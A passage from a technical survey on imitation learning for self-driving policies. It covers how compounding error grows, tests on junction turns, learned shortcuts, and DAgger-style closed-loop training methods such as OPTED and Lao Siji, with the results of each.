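|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 400 | 33% | 0.4 | 71 | 160 |
| 1,200 | 70% | 1.2 | 502 | 1,440 |

Doubling the drive from 200 to 400 steps almost quadruples the number of bad steps. The growth slows down later because the number of bad steps can't exceed the total number of steps. In the last row, the bound is larger than that total, so it adds no information. At this error rate, this happens for drives longer than 50 seconds.

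The bound assumes that costs stay between 0 and 1 and that $\varepsilon$ is measured over all the situations the expert encounters, not just the recorded ones. It counts any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. This suits a policy that chooses between "left", "right" and "straight" better than one that outputs a steering value. A policy whose steering is always off by 0.01 disagrees with the expert at every step, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Ignoring differences below some tolerance doesn't fully solve the problem, because those differences still change the car's path.

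Nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem in which the extra cost grows with the square of the length. But this growth requires that a single mistake ruin everything that follows, which is often not the case in driving.

### Steering back

A driver who drifts 20 centimetres to the left can usually get back within a second or two. Ross and colleagues express this with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound then becomes

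$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \le\ u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive, provided $u$ doesn't grow with it. If recovery costs at most ten bad steps and $\varepsilon'$ is 0.1%, a 200-step drive has at most two more bad steps on average than the expert's.

However, $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy's own driving produces. Behaviour cloning doesn't control that rate, although data aggregation is meant to reduce it. So the policy's mistakes must be ones that an expert could recover from, and the policy must also have learned to recover from them.

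A simple model of sideways drift shows how much this matters. Let $e_t$ be the car's distance from the expert's line, and suppose that each decision adds 1 centimetre of new error while the policy's response multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1\ \text{cm}$$

With $a = 0.95$, the policy steers back a little at each step and the error settles at 20 centimetres. With $a = 1$, it neither corrects nor amplifies the error, which reaches 2 metres after 200 steps. With $a = 1.02$, it amplifies the error, which reaches almost 26 metres after the same number of steps. The policy makes the same new error at every step in all three cases, which differ only in how it responds to being off the line.

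### Hours on empty roads

Kieto reports a case in which compounding error seems to matter little. He trained a small CARLA policy on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, with no data from the policy's own driving. The policy then drove on the road for hours without a collision or human intervention, on both training routes and routes held out from training.

At 20 decisions a second, the policy makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% chance of error per decision would mean about 72 errors an hour. It could hardly have driven for hours if each error had been irreversible, so it must have corrected most of them. Kieto also saw it leave the lane or the road, steer back and carry on. The training data had no demonstrations designed to teach this, but each recording started up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees off the normal position. Kieto suspects that the autopilot's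 small corrections taught the policy to make larger ones, but he hasn't tested this.

The evidence is much weaker than a benchmark result because Kieto did not use a fixed set of routes or record route completion and infractions. Avoiding collisions is also a modest achievement when there is no other traffic. A policy that sometimes left the road would have failed many of the tests described earlier, even if it came back. Kieto proposes starting the car up to 3 metres and 30 degrees off course and measuring how often it recovers within five seconds, but has not run this test.

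The simulator also gave the policy precise guidance. It calculated the policy's lane points from the car's exact position, and it drew lane points into the camera images during data collection and driving. The policy could use these points to locate the lane and steer back after drifting. The case therefore shows that errors need not accumulate on an empty road with precise guidance, but it is poor evidence about a policy that has to find the lane from ordinary camera images.

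### Newer results on error growth

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead take the number of recorded drives as given and ask how a cloned policy's shortfall depends on their length. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning low probability to the expert's actions. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the policy uses one rule throughout the drive. Leaving out constants, they show that

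$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\ \lesssim\ T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The older analysis has $T^2$ in place of $T$.

The improvement comes from analyzing whole drives instead of single steps. Regardless of the drive's length, the chance that the trained policy departs from the expert at any point is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$. A departure can spoil at most $T$ steps, so the total error grows in proportion to $T$. Ross and Bagnell's result still holds for a fixed error rate per step. If the policy needs a separate rule for each step, it has more to learn from the same recordings, and the total error again grows in proportion to $T^2$.

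Foster and colleagues also trained policies to control a simulated walking figure and play an Atari game. They scaled the rewards so that longer tasks didn't count for more, and found that performance did not get worse as the tasks became longer.

Driving fits the theorem's assumptions less well. The theorem requires that one of the available policies match the expert, which is impossible if the expert brakes for a pedestrian whom the policy's cameras can't see. Human drivers also don't always react the same way to the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for experts who vary like this, although growth becomes linear under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

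Steering and acceleration cause a further difficulty because they are continuous. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* measures whether a policy reproduces the expert's exact choices, so a steering value of 0.101 counts as a different choice from 0.100. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the theorem would require a kind of closeness to the expert that is unachievable in continuous control, even when the expert is deterministic.

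Results for continuous actions are more pessimistic than the original bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with task length. This can happen even if the system is smooth and stable, so that deviations die out under the expert's control. An expert who stays close to one line shows the right action there but gives little information about how it should change a short distance away. A policy can therefore match the demonstrations closely and still have an $a$ above 1 in the drift model.

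The result that errors can grow exponentially in stable systems applies to policies of a simple form, with smooth average actions and simple randomness. More flexible policies may avoid exponential growth, but as they learn, their driving error shrinks more slowly than their error on the expert's data. In unstable systems, where deviations can grow on their own, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

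These worst-case results show that difficult problems exist, but not that driving is one of them. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiment also has continuous actions. Theory alone allows anything from no error growth to exponential growth, so measurements of actual policies are more informative.

### A test on 269 turns

Gao and colleagues looked for compounding error in one of the most basic manoeuvres, a left or right turn of about 90 degrees. Their benchmark, LaWanle, contains 57 turns from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. A human driver completed every turn in the original recordings. They tested six released models and their own policy, which they built from openpilot's lane-keeping model and trained further, partly on its own driving in AlpaSim.

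| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| py123d_garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' own policy | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

No model passed 80% of the turns on any benchmark, and models tend to do best on the benchmark their developers used. The HUGSIM results are the least certain because its 99 turns are at only 22 places. WA-JEPA's pass rate on HUGSIM is 68%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 83%.

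Turning was much harder than driving straight. On Odyssey, Gao and colleagues' policy, py123d_garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR passed 33–56% of the turns but completed 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road. UniAD and AutoVLA also struggled on straight road. In about nine out of ten failed turns, the released models hit no other vehicle, so traffic was seldom the reason for the failure.

A comparison of py123d_garage's plans on 14 AlpaSim turns gives direct evidence of compounding error. The researchers counted a plan as wrong if, two seconds ahead, it had left a corridor around the human's path without coming back, or went straight on where the path turned. Inside the junction, 2–3% of plans were wrong when the car was placed where the human driver had been, compared with 12% when the model drove. The model could usually plan the turn from the human's positions, but it made several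 times as many errors from positions it had reached by its own driving.

### Where passing and failing drives separate

The usual account of compounding error suggests that a car drifts further and further off line before it fails. To test this, Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight starts. Seven are normally 25 metres before the junction. One is the standard start, and the other six shift the car half a metre left or right, rotate it 3 degrees left or right, or raise or lower its speed by 1 m/s. The eighth is 40 metres before the junction. The other two simulators have no such variants, because a drive that started at the turn often ended differently from the full drive.

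Most models had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. AutoVLA had mixed results on 69%. Yet most models reduced these starting differences as they approached the junction. Ten metres before it, the differences in heading and speed were largely gone, but a fifth to a half of the sideways shift remained at the entry.

The car's heading as it approached the junction did little to predict which drives would fail. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had a heading within 2 degrees of the passing drives on the same turn, and two in five of these still failed. Gao and colleagues then compared pairs of failing and passing drives. Before the junction, the failing car was further from the human's heading in 42–63% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Five metres past the junction entry, the failing car was further from the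 human's heading in 82% of the pairs.

The failing cars also had not drifted unusually far from the human's path when they first made a wrong plan inside the junction. Their median distance from it at that point was 0.23–0.52 metres, depending on the benchmark, while cars in successful turns were typically more than 0.8 metres from it.

In the drift model, $a$ seems to be below 1 on the approach and above 1 inside the junction, at least in the turns that fail. This fits errors compounding locally better than errors building up steadily over the whole drive. The pattern differs between models. For UniAD and for Gao and colleagues' own policy, the sideways offset remaining at the junction entry helped predict failure, and AutoVLA's drives varied along the whole approach.

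### Rotating the car and correcting the plan

A heading error that precedes a failure may not cause it, so Gao and colleagues introduced one deliberately. They chose turns that a model had passed, rotated the car on the spot at the junction entry and let the model continue. As a control, they moved the car sideways by 5 centimetres instead. In a further experiment, they made the car follow a wrong plan for half a second inside the junction, which changed its heading by 3–6 degrees but its position by no more than 10 centimetres. The table shows how many previously passed turns then failed.

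| Change | py123d_garage (AlpaSim) | Own policy (AlpaSim) | WA-JEPA (HUGSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 5 cm | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotation of 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotation of 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotation of 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotation of 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
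| Wrong plan for 0.5 s, towards the inside | 6 of 16 | 11 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Wrong plan for 0.5 s, towards the outside | 1 of 17 | 3 of 27 | 9 of 44 |

A 4-degree rotation made between a fifth and a third of the turns fail, but only in one direction for each model. A car that kept this heading error would be 0.7 metres off course after 10 metres, so a policy has to correct it fairly soon. After the car had followed the wrong plan inward for half a second, neither py123d_garage nor the researchers' own policy ever steered back in its first new plan.

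The 5-centimetre shift shows that not every disturbance makes turns fail, but it is too small to show that position errors are harmless. Some of the counts are also small. Before the experiment, the researchers set a criterion for whether the inward rotation supported heading error as a cause of failure. Their own policy met it, but WA-JEPA, which fails towards the outside of turns, did not.

They then tried the reverse on turns that had failed. For each plan the model produced, the software measured the difference between the car's heading and the human's and rotated the plan to compensate. The median correction was only 0.7 degrees per plan on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. With these corrections, the car finished 36 of 71 failed turns without incident: 7 of 10 AlpaSim turns for py123d_garage, 9 of 19 for the researchers' own policy, and 20 of 42 Odyssey turns in which three models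 had run wide.

A control experiment applied rotations of the same size but with a random sign, so that some pointed the wrong way. These rescued only 3 of the 71 turns. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the correction, not from disturbing the plan. Correcting the sideways offset as well gave no further improvement. The method can't be a remedy because it needs the human's path, which no model has during a real drive.

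Together, the experiments provide good evidence that these models correct small heading errors too weakly inside junctions, but they do not explain why. The side on which a turn fails differs between models, which is evidence against a single mechanism, and about half of the failed turns in the correction experiment still failed. In smaller tests, later turn commands, inaccurate routes, infrequent planning and flaws in the rendered images did not explain the failures. Slow reactions did not explain them either. When the researchers briefly delayed a model's new plans after a rotation, so that the car followed its old path turned by the same angle, almost no additional turns failed and some succeeded.

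Entry speed remains a possible cause. Limiting the car to the human's speed rescued 5 of 17 failed Odyssey turns for the researchers' own policy, compared with 1 of 20 in the control. But in four of those five, the car still left the lanes of its route.

### Learned shortcuts

A policy can also fail because it learned the wrong rule from good data. Suppose a policy receives the car's current speed, and the recordings include a 30-second wait at a red light. At 20 frames a second, the car is stationary in 600 frames, and the driver sets off in only one of them. The rule "if the car is stopped, stay stopped" is right in the other 599. In a closed-loop test, a policy with this rule might never move again after its first stop.

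A learned shortcut is a rule that works in the recordings for a reason that doesn't hold during a drive. Unlike compounding error, it can make the policy do the wrong thing without any earlier mistake, even when the car is exactly where the expert would have been. Testers can look for a shortcut by leaving the car where it is and changing one of the policy's inputs.

WA-JEPA's most common failure on HUGSIM was not taking the turn at all, and it hardly uses the turn command it receives. When Gao and colleagues changed the command from "left" to "right" at T-junctions, the end of WA-JEPA's plan moved by less than 1 degree, while the plans of UniAD and AutoVLA turned by about 80 degrees.

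WA-JEPA rarely needed the navigation command during training. In 78% of the recorded turns, the car's past motion already showed that it was turning, and the images often showed which way the road went. Even when the researchers set the command to "straight", WA-JEPA's plans followed the recorded turn in 279 of 300 NAVSIM test scenes. At a junction where the road also continues straight ahead, the images don't show which way the car should go, and the model tends to drive straight on. Training on more recordings of the same kind probably wouldn't change this.

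The two problems can also occur together. DrivoR follows its turn command mainly at low speed, presumably because human drivers in its training data usually slowed down before turning. On HUGSIM, its median speed on reaching the junctions where it missed the turn was 8.6 m/s, too fast for the command to have much effect. When the researchers gave the model a speed input of 2 m/s without changing the car's actual speed, it turned in 63 of 110 cases it had previously missed and passed 33. When they slowed the car itself to 2.5 m/s, it turned in the same 63 cases but passed only 13, because it stalled in the turn or swung into the kerb.

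## Does repeatedly collecting data from the policy's own driving reduce failures?

In simulation, a policy leaves the road and its route less often after training on labelled situations from its own driving. Three recent studies using AlpaSim support this, though two are from largely the same team. The evidence that such training prevents collisions with other road users is much weaker.

### The DAgger algorithm

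Behaviour cloning covers only the situations that the expert got into. Data aggregation (DAgger), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, adds the situations that the policy gets into. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive and store the situations it reaches.
3. Label each of these situations with the action the expert would have taken there.
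4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

Suppose the policy takes a bend too wide and ends up half a metre from the kerb, still steering straight ahead. The expert would steer back towards the middle of the lane, so the stored example pairs this view with that correction. Training on such examples aims to bring the factor $a$ in the drift model below 1 in the places where the policy actually drifts.

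A poor early policy can spend most of a drive in situations that a better one would never reach. The algorithm therefore allows the expert to share the driving in round $i$:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

At each step of round $i$, the car follows the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\beta_i$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi_i$ otherwise. The label is the expert's action in both cases. The first round normally uses $\beta_1 = 1$, so it just records the expert driving. After that, $\beta_i$ can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half each round.

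Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The policy steered a kart at fixed speed from small camera images, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, more laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

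In Super Mario Bros., the second game tested, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of what to do when right up against one. DAgger added those positions to the data, labeled with the actions the expert would take to get out of them.

### Why the error can grow in proportion to time

The earlier bound $uT\varepsilon'$ grows in proportion to the length of the drive $T$, but it needs a low error rate $\varepsilon'$ in the situations that the policy's own driving produces. DAgger provides a way to get one. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average error of a policy $\pi$ in the situations reached in round $i$, and let

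$$\varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)$$

be the lowest average error that any single policy could have had over all $N$ rounds. Each new policy is the best fit to everything collected so far. For suitable loss functions, a standard result about learning from a stream of data then gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\ \le\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. This assumes that the policy does all the driving after the first round. At least one policy in the series must do as well as the average, so at least one has an error of no more than $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ in its own situations. Putting this into the earlier bound gives

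$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

when the number of rounds is of the order of $uT$. The last term stands for a cost that does not grow with the length of the drive.

As before, the growth is linear only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes easily enough that $u$ does not grow with $T$. The policy must also be able to reproduce the expert's actions, or $\varepsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds the researchers run. It can't reproduce them when the expert reacts to something the policy's camera doesn't capture.

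The theorem's conditions fit modern driving policies poorly. Its proof requires a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed policy. Ross and colleagues obtain this from strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards around it. The losses of neural networks generally do not have this shape. The theorem also requires many rounds. A 20-second AlpaSim scene has 200 decisions, so with $u = 10$ it would require roughly 2,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In one of the studies below, five rounds were enough for a large improvement, which the theorem does not explain.

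### The cost of labelling bad situations

With DAgger, an expert has to judge situations it did not choose, which is awkward for a person. Someone who turns a steering wheel while the policy controls the car gets no response from the car, and so has trouble judging how far to turn.

Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, changed how the expert labels data to make DAgger practical for a real car in car parks. The expert clicks on the point in the camera image that the car should head for, and software calculates the steering and speed from it. A click on safe ground is a sensible label even if the car then goes elsewhere.

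The policy also has to reach bad situations before anyone can label them. This can be dangerous on a real road, which is one reason later methods hand control to the expert when the policy seems uncertain. In a simulator, the main drawback is computing time. Da Col and colleagues timed one round of their method on eight large graphics processors. Driving 32 scenes took 524 seconds, about 96% of the total, while labelling them took 13.5 seconds and updating the policy took 6.

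A programmed or learned teacher makes labelling easy, but it can't label every situation usefully. The map-based teacher in *Lao Siji* provides no label when the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off its reference line, or when the car can't return to the line without cornering too hard.

A teacher that drives well may still be a poor source of labels. In a simplified simulator, Da Col and colleagues compared two teachers that remembered earlier moments with one that acted only on the current situation. The teachers with memory completed more of their scenes successfully, but the policies that learned from them drove only 56–66% as far between infractions as their teachers did, compared with 90% for the policy that learned from the memoryless teacher. The researchers suggest that a teacher with memory is at a disadvantage when it has to judge a single moment from a drive that isn't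 its own. The policy also can't copy decisions that depend on a history it doesn't receive.

### Noise, recovery data and guided driving

Several methods teach a policy to recover without having an expert label the policy's driving. They differ in who drives during data collection.

| Method | Who drives | Label | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The policy, sometimes with the expert | The expert's action | Those the policy reaches |
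| DART | The expert, with noise added to the commands | The action the expert intended | Those near the expert's path |
| Recovery data | Varies; the car starts from a disturbed position | A way back | Those the designers choose |
| RoaD | The policy, guided towards the expert's behaviour | The guided drive | Those between the policy's drive and the expert's |

DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the expert in control, so a half-trained policy never drives and the expert can respond to the car in the normal way. Suppose the expert is driving straight and the software adds a small steering error to the left. The car drifts, the expert steers right to correct it, and the recording pairs the drifted position with the intended correction. But random noise mostly produces small, brief deviations, and it rarely puts the car where it would be if a policy had failed to start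 a turn. DART reduces this mismatch by adjusting the noise to resemble the current policy's errors.

Recovery data start with the car already out of place, so the policy doesn't have to drift there first. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted camera images for ALVINN were an early version. Designers can create as many examples of a particular error as they like, but they have to guess which errors the policy will make.

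*RoaD* (2025) uses the policy's own drives as new demonstrations, after guiding them towards expert behaviour. According to Da Col and colleagues, the policy proposes several plans at each step and the software executes the one closest to the human recording. If the car still strays too far, a recovery mode brings it back to the recorded path. The method needs a recording but no expert to query. However, the recording only shows how to drive well from the recorded position, so it becomes a worse guide the further the car is from there.

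### OPTED's design

Da Col and colleagues built OPTED around a privileged teacher, which they trained by reinforcement learning in PufferDrive, a simulator that does not render images. The reward increases with progress along the route and decreases when the teacher collides or leaves the road. An infraction does not end a training drive, so the teacher also learns what to do after a mistake. A DAgger teacher needs this ability because it must provide actions for the positions the policy reaches after its own mistakes.

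The camera policy then drives in AlpaSim. At each step, the software copies the situation into the teacher's simulator and lets the teacher drive on from there for a few seconds. The teacher's positions become the policy's target path. Each round adds 32 new drives. Unlike the original DAgger, which accumulates old drives, OPTED keeps only the 512 most recent, so the training data reflect the current policy's mistakes.

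The researchers applied this to two policies. One was a camera-based version of TransFuser that also receives the car's speed and acceleration. The other was VaVAM, which builds on a video model, uses a single front camera and does not receive the car's speed. In both, they trained only the part that turns image features into a path.

The researchers compared OPTED with the unmodified policies and with two other kinds of training on the same 1,669 scenes. The first was more behaviour cloning, using the human recordings rendered in AlpaSim, which separates the benefit of adapting to the simulator from that of closed-loop data. The second was RoaD's recovery mode. Whenever the policy's plan departed from the human path by more than 3 metres, the software bent the plan back over the next two seconds and used the result as the training target. The researchers could not use RoaD's selection among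 several plans because the two policies output only one plan at a time. The comparison therefore covers only part of RoaD, as implemented by the developers of a competing method.

### Results for TransFuser and VaVAM

The table gives the averages on 441 held-out scenes. The last column is the open-loop average displacement error (ADE) over three seconds.

| Policy and training | Scene score (%) | At-fault collisions (% of scenes) | Kilometres per infraction | Open-loop error (m) |
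|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, unmodified | 26.5 | 10.2 | 0.23 | 4.34 |
| + more cloning | 12.8 | 26.0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| + RoaD recovery mode | 32.9 | 17.1 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| + OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| VaVAM, unmodified | 3.9 | 18.6 | 0.08 | 6.78 |
| + more cloning | 25.2 | 12.8 | 0.18 | 4.43 |
| + RoaD recovery mode | 30.7 | 11.0 | 0.22 | 4.92 |
| + OPTED | 37.1 | 13.5 | 0.25 | 6.20 |

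Additional behaviour cloning cut TransFuser's open-loop error from 4.34 to 0.60 metres but halved its scene score. The policy became much better at copying the human from positions the human had reached, but worse at driving from positions it reached itself. Both methods that used the policy's own driving had a higher scene score than cloning, but also a larger open-loop error.

Cloning accounted for most of VaVAM's improvement, raising its scene score from 3.9 to 25.2. OPTED scored 12 points higher than cloning. The unmodified policy evidently performed poorly on AlpaSim's images and roads, so comparing OPTED only with that policy would greatly overstate the value of closed-loop data.

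OPTED has the highest scene score for both policies, but its advantage over the RoaD recovery mode is smaller on other measures. For TransFuser, the distance per infraction is nearly the same (0.43 against 0.42 kilometres). For VaVAM, OPTED's scene score is 6.4 points higher, but the RoaD scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three training runs.

Both policies also improved on the private scenes of the AlpaSim challenge. VaVAM's score rose from 6.7 to 35.8. TransFuser's rose from 25.1 to 32.2, a gain about half as large as on the public scenes.

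### Whether longer drives explain the extra collisions

After OPTED, TransFuser had an at-fault collision in 23.4% of scenes, up from 10.2%. Da Col and colleagues attribute the increase to longer drives, since fewer now end early with the car off the road. They report that off-road events nearly halved and that the distance between collisions was comparable before and after OPTED.

The published rates allow a rough check. Let $c$ be the share of scenes with an at-fault collision, $o$ the share with an off-road event and $K$ the distance per infraction. If the two events rarely happen at the same moment, the average distance per collision is

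$$\frac{K\,(c+o)}{c}$$

After more cloning, TransFuser collided in 26.0% of scenes and left the road in 21.3%. It drove 0.24 kilometres per failure of either kind, so it covered about 0.24 × (0.260 + 0.213) = 0.11 kilometres per scene and had one collision every 0.44 kilometres. With the RoaD recovery mode, it left the road in 14.0% of scenes, drove about 0.13 kilometres per scene and had one collision every 0.76 kilometres. RoaD reduced both kinds of failure compared with cloning, even though the car drove further.

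For OPTED, the answer depends on how often the unmodified policy left the road. The table assumes that OPTED halved that rate exactly.

| Off-road rate before OPTED | Distance per collision before | Distance per collision after |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.57 km | 0.57 km |
| 20% | 0.68 km | 0.61 km |
| 30% | 0.91 km | 0.71 km |

In each case the car drives more than 70 metres further per scene after OPTED, which accounts for most or all of the rise in collisions. The researchers' explanation is therefore plausible, but it only supports the claim that collisions per kilometre stayed about the same or rose somewhat, not that OPTED made TransFuser better at avoiding other vehicles.

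With plain cloning, TransFuser drove 0.44 kilometres per collision, less than every starting value in the table. It therefore probably did become more likely to hit other vehicles, rather than colliding more only because it drove farther.

VaVAM collided in 18.6% of scenes before OPTED and 13.5% after. Cloning alone reduced the rate to 12.8%, so the improvement can't be attributed to the policy's own driving data.

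### Limits of the teacher and the controller

OPTED's policies learned from a teacher that was far from perfect. When the researchers converted the teacher's driving into waypoints and ran it in AlpaSim like any other policy, it scored 64.8% and drove 0.78 kilometres per infraction. With its native steering and acceleration commands, it drove 1.75 kilometres per infraction, so the conversion to waypoints lost part of the teacher's skill before the camera policy learned from it.

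For VaVAM, a change to the controller mattered more than the choice between RoaD and OPTED. VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed, and on motorways it often plans as if the car were going much more slowly than it is. AlpaSim's default controller turned the hard braking these plans required into swerving. When the researchers limited the combined braking and cornering force, the OPTED version's scene score rose from 37.1 to 50.6 without further training. This suggests that some of the remaining off-road events were not caused by errors in the labels or in the policy's estimate of where the road went.

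In a separate experiment, the researchers compared OPTED with reinforcement learning applied directly to the policy. Both policy and teacher received object positions and maps instead of images, which made it practical to run millions of drives. OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's scene score after 6,800 drives, compared with 6.2 million for reinforcement learning, but the 6,800 excludes the 22 million image-free drives used to train the teacher. The final scores were similar, at 93.0% and 93.9%, though the policy trained with reinforcement learning drove farther per infraction, 3.47 kilometres against 2.86.

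### Lao Siji's corrections to the path

*Lao Siji* applies DAgger more narrowly. Its teacher corrects only the car's path. Starting from the position the policy has reached, it computes a smooth path that returns the car to the route within 2 to 3 seconds. The target never includes slowing down.

The researchers first trained openpilot on human recordings. They then ran five rounds of closed-loop collection. One round used 1,031 scenes from the nuPlan recordings, and the other four all used the same 719 scenes from NVIDIA's recordings. As in the original algorithm, each new policy learned from all the data collected so far. Every training run started from openpilot's released parameters.

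The five rounds raised the AlpaSim score by 0.142, from about 0.77 to 0.91. Without the rule-based speed layer, the same training raised the score by more, from 0.466 to 0.785, so the layer is not responsible for the gain. Longer training is also unlikely to explain it. The later policies trained for almost twice as many steps as the first one, but training longer on the human recordings alone did not measurably improve the score.

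They then removed one ingredient at a time from the final training:

| Change to the final training | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No teacher-labelled samples from the policy's own driving | −0.117 |
| No human recordings seen from shifted or rotated positions | −0.063 |
| No samples from the policy's own driving that lack a target path | −0.008 (within the noise) |

Without the teacher-labelled samples, the policy lost most of its improvement from the five rounds. These comparisons reuse drives collected with the full method, so they measure what each component adds to the last training run, not how the policy would have performed if that component had been left out from the start.

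The third row covers situations for which the policy receives no target path, only a penalty for planning too close to the road edge, another vehicle or, in some scenes, the wrong lane. Adding these situations does not measurably improve the score when the teacher's labels are present. In an earlier version without a teacher, the same situations raised the score by 0.111, but most of this gain disappeared without the penalty. Including the policy's own situations in the data is therefore not enough without a signal that shows what is wrong with the plan made there.

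Training the policy to imitate the recorded human drives directly, instead of the teacher, lowered the score by 0.071 on the training scenes. When the car is a second late and a metre to the side, the recording no longer matches its position or the traffic around it. The teacher therefore uses the human path only for the driver's preferred position in the lane.

### Which failures fell in Lao Siji

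The score improved most in scenes where the policy had to turn or change lanes, rising by 0.38 for right turns, 0.30 for left turns and 0.23 for lane changes. In the turn scenes, the car left its route 3 times, down from 21, and left the road 6 times, down from 14. The gains were 0.06 in scenes with crossing traffic and 0.05 in scenes with a start from a stop line, both too small to distinguish from noise.

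Front collisions did not fall, as the earlier failure counts showed, and they stayed between 12 and 18 of the 433 scenes in every version with a training ingredient removed. The teacher never demonstrated braking, so *Lao Siji* leaves open whether DAgger could reduce these collisions with suitable labels. The flat count does show that a policy can hold its path better without hitting fewer vehicles.

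OPTED's labels include speed, since its teacher supplies a complete path with timing, but TransFuser's collisions per kilometre still show no clear improvement. This result is hard to interpret because AlpaSim's replayed traffic can't brake for the ego vehicle.

### Teaching a policy to turn

Gao and colleagues tested whether the same kind of training could teach a policy to turn at junctions. As released, their policy passed 19% of LaWanle's AlpaSim turns. It passed 51% after training on human recordings and 76% after the closed-loop rounds. The experiment examines one skill more closely than *Lao Siji* does, but the two share a training method and several researchers, so it does not independently confirm the method.

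The policy also improved in simulators where it had not trained. Its pass rate rose from 11% for the released model to 56% for the final one on Odyssey, and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Leaving out the samples labelled from the policy's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three benchmarks. Removing the speed layer lowered the overall AlpaSim score but did not change the pass rate for turns.

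On Odyssey, most of the gain from closed-loop data came from the policy reaching more junctions. Before the closed-loop rounds, it failed to reach 13% of the turns. On turns it reached both before and after those rounds, the gain was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 13. The closed-loop data clearly helped the policy stay on its route, but the Odyssey result is weak evidence that the data improved how well it turned.

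### Recovery data at junctions

The final policy still failed many turns, often after a heading error of a few degrees inside the junction. Gao and colleagues tried to correct this with recovery data. They pushed the car sideways or rotated it near junctions in the training scenes and had the teacher label the way back. They collected 9,091 such situations and used them for a quarter of the examples in 12,000 further training steps.

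The policy learned to recover from deliberate pushes, completing 23 of 27 turns without incident after a push, compared with 14 for a control policy trained for equally long without the new data. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the control on any benchmark, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower. Including the pushes from the start of the final training, instead of adding them afterwards, did not help either.

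The retrained policy had learned to recover by following its input route. When the researchers shifted that route sideways by 1.75 metres, the planned path moved by 38% of the shift, twice as much as for the control. Following the route works in AlpaSim, where the route is accurate, but Odyssey's route can be several metres off the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy drove cleanly, the retrained policy drove 2 cleanly with the supplied route and 11 with a route that followed the lane.

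Gao and colleagues then made the route unreliable during collection, so that the policy would have to use its view of the road. The policy trained this way depended on the route no more than the control did. When it was trained from three different starting policies, its pass rate on Odyssey turns was 8 percentage points higher than theirs, and a second variant gained 9 points.

Most of the apparent gain from collecting new data probably came from extra training. When the original training continued for the same 12,000 steps with no new data, the policy passed 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than after 6,000 steps. None of the versions with unreliable routes had a measurable advantage over this longer control. The longer control exists for only one starting point, so the new data may still have a small benefit.

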